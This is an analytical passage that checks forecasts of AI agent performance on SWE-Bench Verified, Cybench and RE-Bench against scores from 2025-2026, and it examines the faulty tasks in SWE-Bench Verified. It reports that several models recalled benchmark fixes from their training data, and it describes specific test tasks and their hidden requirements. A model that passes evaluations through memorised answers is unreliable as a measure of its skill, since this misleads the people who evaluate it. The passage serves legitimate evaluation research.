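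By January 2026 the figure was about 76%. On the SWE-bench leaderboard kept by Vals AI, a company that tests models, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro both scored 76.4% in mini-SWE-agent, and GPT-5.2 scored 75.8%. *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026) describes a separate run by the SWE-bench team, in which Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% and GPT-5.2 72.8%. The two runs differ by three points on GPT-5.2, so small differences between these scores don't mean much.

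Simple agents scored about five points below the best agents, compared with the forecast gap of 33 points. Both scores came from agents using the same model, Opus 4.5.

This is only a loose test of the forecast, which was about the authors' own scaffold. That scaffold had more tools than mini-SWE-agent but capped each run at 2 million tokens. GPT-5.2 used an average of 2.09 million tokens per task in the Vals AI runs, so the cap would have cut off many of its runs if both count tokens in the same way. Such details can affect scores considerably. Epoch AI's SWE-bench scores improved significantly after it upgraded its scaffold, test environment and token limits in February 2026, though the scaffold was still a simple loop.

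The models had changed too. Pimpale and colleagues meant their low-elicitation forecast to exclude extra inference compute, such as long reasoning, but the exclusion was incomplete because they ran o1, a reasoning model. Most leading models of late 2025 could reason at length before acting, and the mini-SWE-agent score for Opus 4.5 on the Vals AI leaderboard comes from its thinking mode. Long reasoning might therefore explain the whole miss.

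Anthropic's results make that doubtful. Opus 4.5 scored 80.9% with extended thinking off and 80.6% with it on, averaged over five runs each, so longer reasoning gave this model no advantage on these tasks. Training is a more likely explanation. Companies had trained newer models to find a fault, write a test and try again, steps that developers in 2024 had to build into elaborate scaffolds.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports a score of 80.84% on SWE-Bench Verified, averaged over 25 runs. In a small experiment, the score rose to 81.4% when Anthropic added a prompt telling the model to use its tools more than 100 times if it could, write its own tests first and look for root causes. By contrast, the best public scaffold of 2024 nearly doubled Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score.

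Later results reversed the order. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 82.6% in mini-SWE-agent but 76.4% in Codex, OpenAI's coding product, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 88.6% in mini-SWE-agent but 85.8% in Anthropic's Claude Code. Runs in the products cost much less per task, about half as much for GPT-5.5, so the lower scores may reflect less effort rather than lower quality.

Further tuning could probably have added more than the five-point gap suggests. The 80.9% is an average over single runs, whereas some scaffolds that set records in 2024 relied on repeated attempts. In Epoch AI's runs, 87% of the tasks were solved at least once by some model, so a system that made several attempts at each task and chose well among them could score higher.

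For Cybench, the same result has to be compared with the forecasts for both kinds of agent. Anthropic gave Opus 4.5 a code editor and a terminal on a machine with standard hacking tools installed, a setup similar to the simple scaffold in Pimpale's paper. Opus 4.5 scored 82%, 27 points above the low forecast of 55%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier and weaker model, had scored 60%.

### When agents crossed the thresholds

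The forecast dates for 90% on SWE-Bench Verified and Cybench, and for 1.0 on RE-Bench, had all been settled by September 2026.

| Threshold | Predicted date | Reached |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified 90%, best agents | March 2026 | April 2026 |
| SWE-Bench Verified 90%, simple agents | January 2028 | by September 2026 |
| Cybench 90%, best agents | December 2026 | February 2026 |
| RE-Bench 1.0 | December 2026 | by November 2025 |

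The first date was almost exactly right. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 in its *System Card* (2026). *Overview*, an online summary of the card, gives the model's score on SWE-Bench Verified as 93.9%, against 80.8% for Opus 4.6. But the best score departed from the curve along the way, staying at about 81% from November to April and then rising 13 points with a single model.

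Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview because of its hacking abilities. Counting only models on general release would give a later date, but still one well inside the forecast's interval, which ran to September 2027. By 1 September 2026, ten models had passed 90% in mini-SWE-agent on the Vals AI leaderboard, led by Claude Opus 5 at 97.0%, DeepSeek V4 Pro at 96.4% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 96.2%. Simple agents were thus at least 16 months ahead of their predicted date. Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models.

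On Cybench, Opus 4.6 solved an average of 93% of challenges per attempt and solved every challenge at least once in 30 attempts. The forecast interval for reaching 90% began two months after this result, in April 2026. It was the only one of the three forecast intervals that missed.

The miss is not certain, because Anthropic ran Opus 4.6 on only 37 of the 40 challenges. If the model had failed the other three, its score on the full set would have been 86%. Anthropic again cites infrastructure and time, and there is no sign that it left those challenges out for being hard, so the model probably did pass 90%. If it didn't, Mythos Preview very likely did in April, with a reported 100%, which would put the crossing in the first month of the interval.

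Agents' average score on RE-Bench reached 1.0 about a year before the forecast's central date. This comparison depends more on the two missing tasks than the comparison with 0.73 does. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 1.13 on the other tasks, so it would have needed an average of about 0.68 on the missing two to keep its overall score at 1.0, which seems likely but not certain. The date falls inside the forecast's interval, but the interval is so wide that almost any plausible result would have.

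### Which step went wrong

The forecast could have failed at either step, from release date to Elo or from Elo to test score. A fair check of the first step compares the leading model's margin over o1 within one Arena table with the 74 points the line predicted. Comparing the top rating in January 2026 with the 1409 from the worked example would be less fair, because the site had changed its calculation by then.

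The test scores can be used to check this indirectly. On the worked example's curve, a simple agent's score of 76.4% corresponds to an Elo of about 1474, which is 139 points above o1's. For the first step to account for the whole miss, ratings would have had to rise almost twice as fast as the line predicted. That is unlikely, because Ho and colleagues found only a small error in their own straight-line forecast of general capability. Most of the error probably came from the second step, because models of a given general ability had become better agents.

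The errors can also be expressed in months. On each forecast curve, the odds of success grow by a constant factor every month, so two published points are enough to estimate when the curve reaches any other score. For RE-Bench, the same calculation uses the score divided by its assumed ceiling. The dates below are approximate because the published figures are rounded.

| Forecast | Score reached in November 2025 | Date on the forecast curve |
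|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified, low | 76.4% | January 2027 |
| Cybench, low | 82% | December 2026 |
| RE-Bench, low | 1.13 | mid-2027 |
| Cybench, high | 82% | July 2026 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, high | 80.9% | October 2025 |

All three low forecasts were more than a year too slow. The first two were off by 14 and 13 months, which suggests a common cause. Elo may have grown faster than forecast, agents may have been better than forecast at each level of Elo, or both. The RE-Bench forecast was further off, but its curve was based on the least data, and more attempts per task could explain part of the difference.

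The high forecast for SWE-Bench Verified is an exception to this pattern. It predicted 87%, fairly close to the actual 80.9%, but this seems to be because two errors cancelled, so the result makes the method look more accurate than it was. Models improved faster than predicted, while the advantage from a better scaffold, which the high curve had carried forward from 2024, mostly disappeared. At scores around 80%, the curves put the best agents about 18 months ahead of simple ones, but running Opus 4.5 outside mini-SWE-agent gained it only about three months of progress on the low curve.

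Scaffolds had given agents little advantage on Cybench, so there was little to lose, and scores reflected almost all of the faster improvement in models. Agents reached the score in the high forecast eight months earlier than predicted.

### Faults in SWE-Bench Verified

Faulty tasks are another possible reason for the shortfall on SWE-Bench Verified. After the best score had stayed near 80% for several months, OpenAI investigated whether the models' limitations explained the remaining failures. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks, 27.6% of the test, that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious faults in at least 59.4% of these tasks.

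The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the reviewed tasks, was hidden tests that accepted only one particular way of writing the fix. In a task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`. The task description never mentions that name, so an agent that solves the problem with a differently named function fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behavior that the task description didn't specify. One SymPy task describes a single bug, but its tests come from a code change that fixed three.

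About 82 tasks, or 16% of the test, are faulty. If no agent could solve them, the highest possible score would be about 84%, below the high forecast of 87%. Epoch AI had earlier estimated an error rate of 5–10% and doubted that bad questions were holding scores at 80%, but it now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

Later scores rule out a hard ceiling at 84%. Claude Opus 5 scored 97.0%, failing only 15 of the 500 tasks. Even if all 15 were faulty, it must have solved at least 67 of the 82 faulty tasks. OpenAI had called these tasks "extremely difficult or impossible", so a model could still solve some of them by somehow meeting the hidden requirement.

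A model might pass tests that require details missing from the complaint by guessing a function's name from the project's conventions, which is a real but narrow skill. It might also have seen the answer in training, because the fixes and later versions of the software are public. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting called `edit_only` that the complaint did not clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the detail that Django, the web framework involved, had added the setting around version 4.1.

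OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every task, over up to 15 turns, to see what they remembered. GPT-5.2 reproduced one fix exactly from a fragment of the complaint. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted, word for word, a comment from code that another fix had changed, and Gemini 3 Flash gave details of a complaint and its fix. All three had evidently seen at least some of the tasks in training. It isn't clear from this how many points they gained, because a model that remembers a fix may also be able to work it out without remembering it.

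For Mythos Preview, Anthropic estimated the likelihood that each solution was memorised, and concluded that memorisation did not explain the improvement over earlier models. Using mini-SWE-agent, Opus 4.5 solved 40% of the 42 tasks that developers had expected to take one to four hours, and Opus 5 solved 90%. Much better engineering could explain that rise, but so could better recall, because a remembered fix saves the most work on the hardest tasks.

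The 80.9% score from November 2025 is therefore hard to count as a failure of the forecast, because an agent that solved every sound task and none of the faulty ones would have scored about 84%, still below the forecast 87%. Any agent above 90% has solved at least 32 of the faulty tasks, so the April 2026 crossing confirms the forecast of the score more firmly than a forecast of engineering skill.
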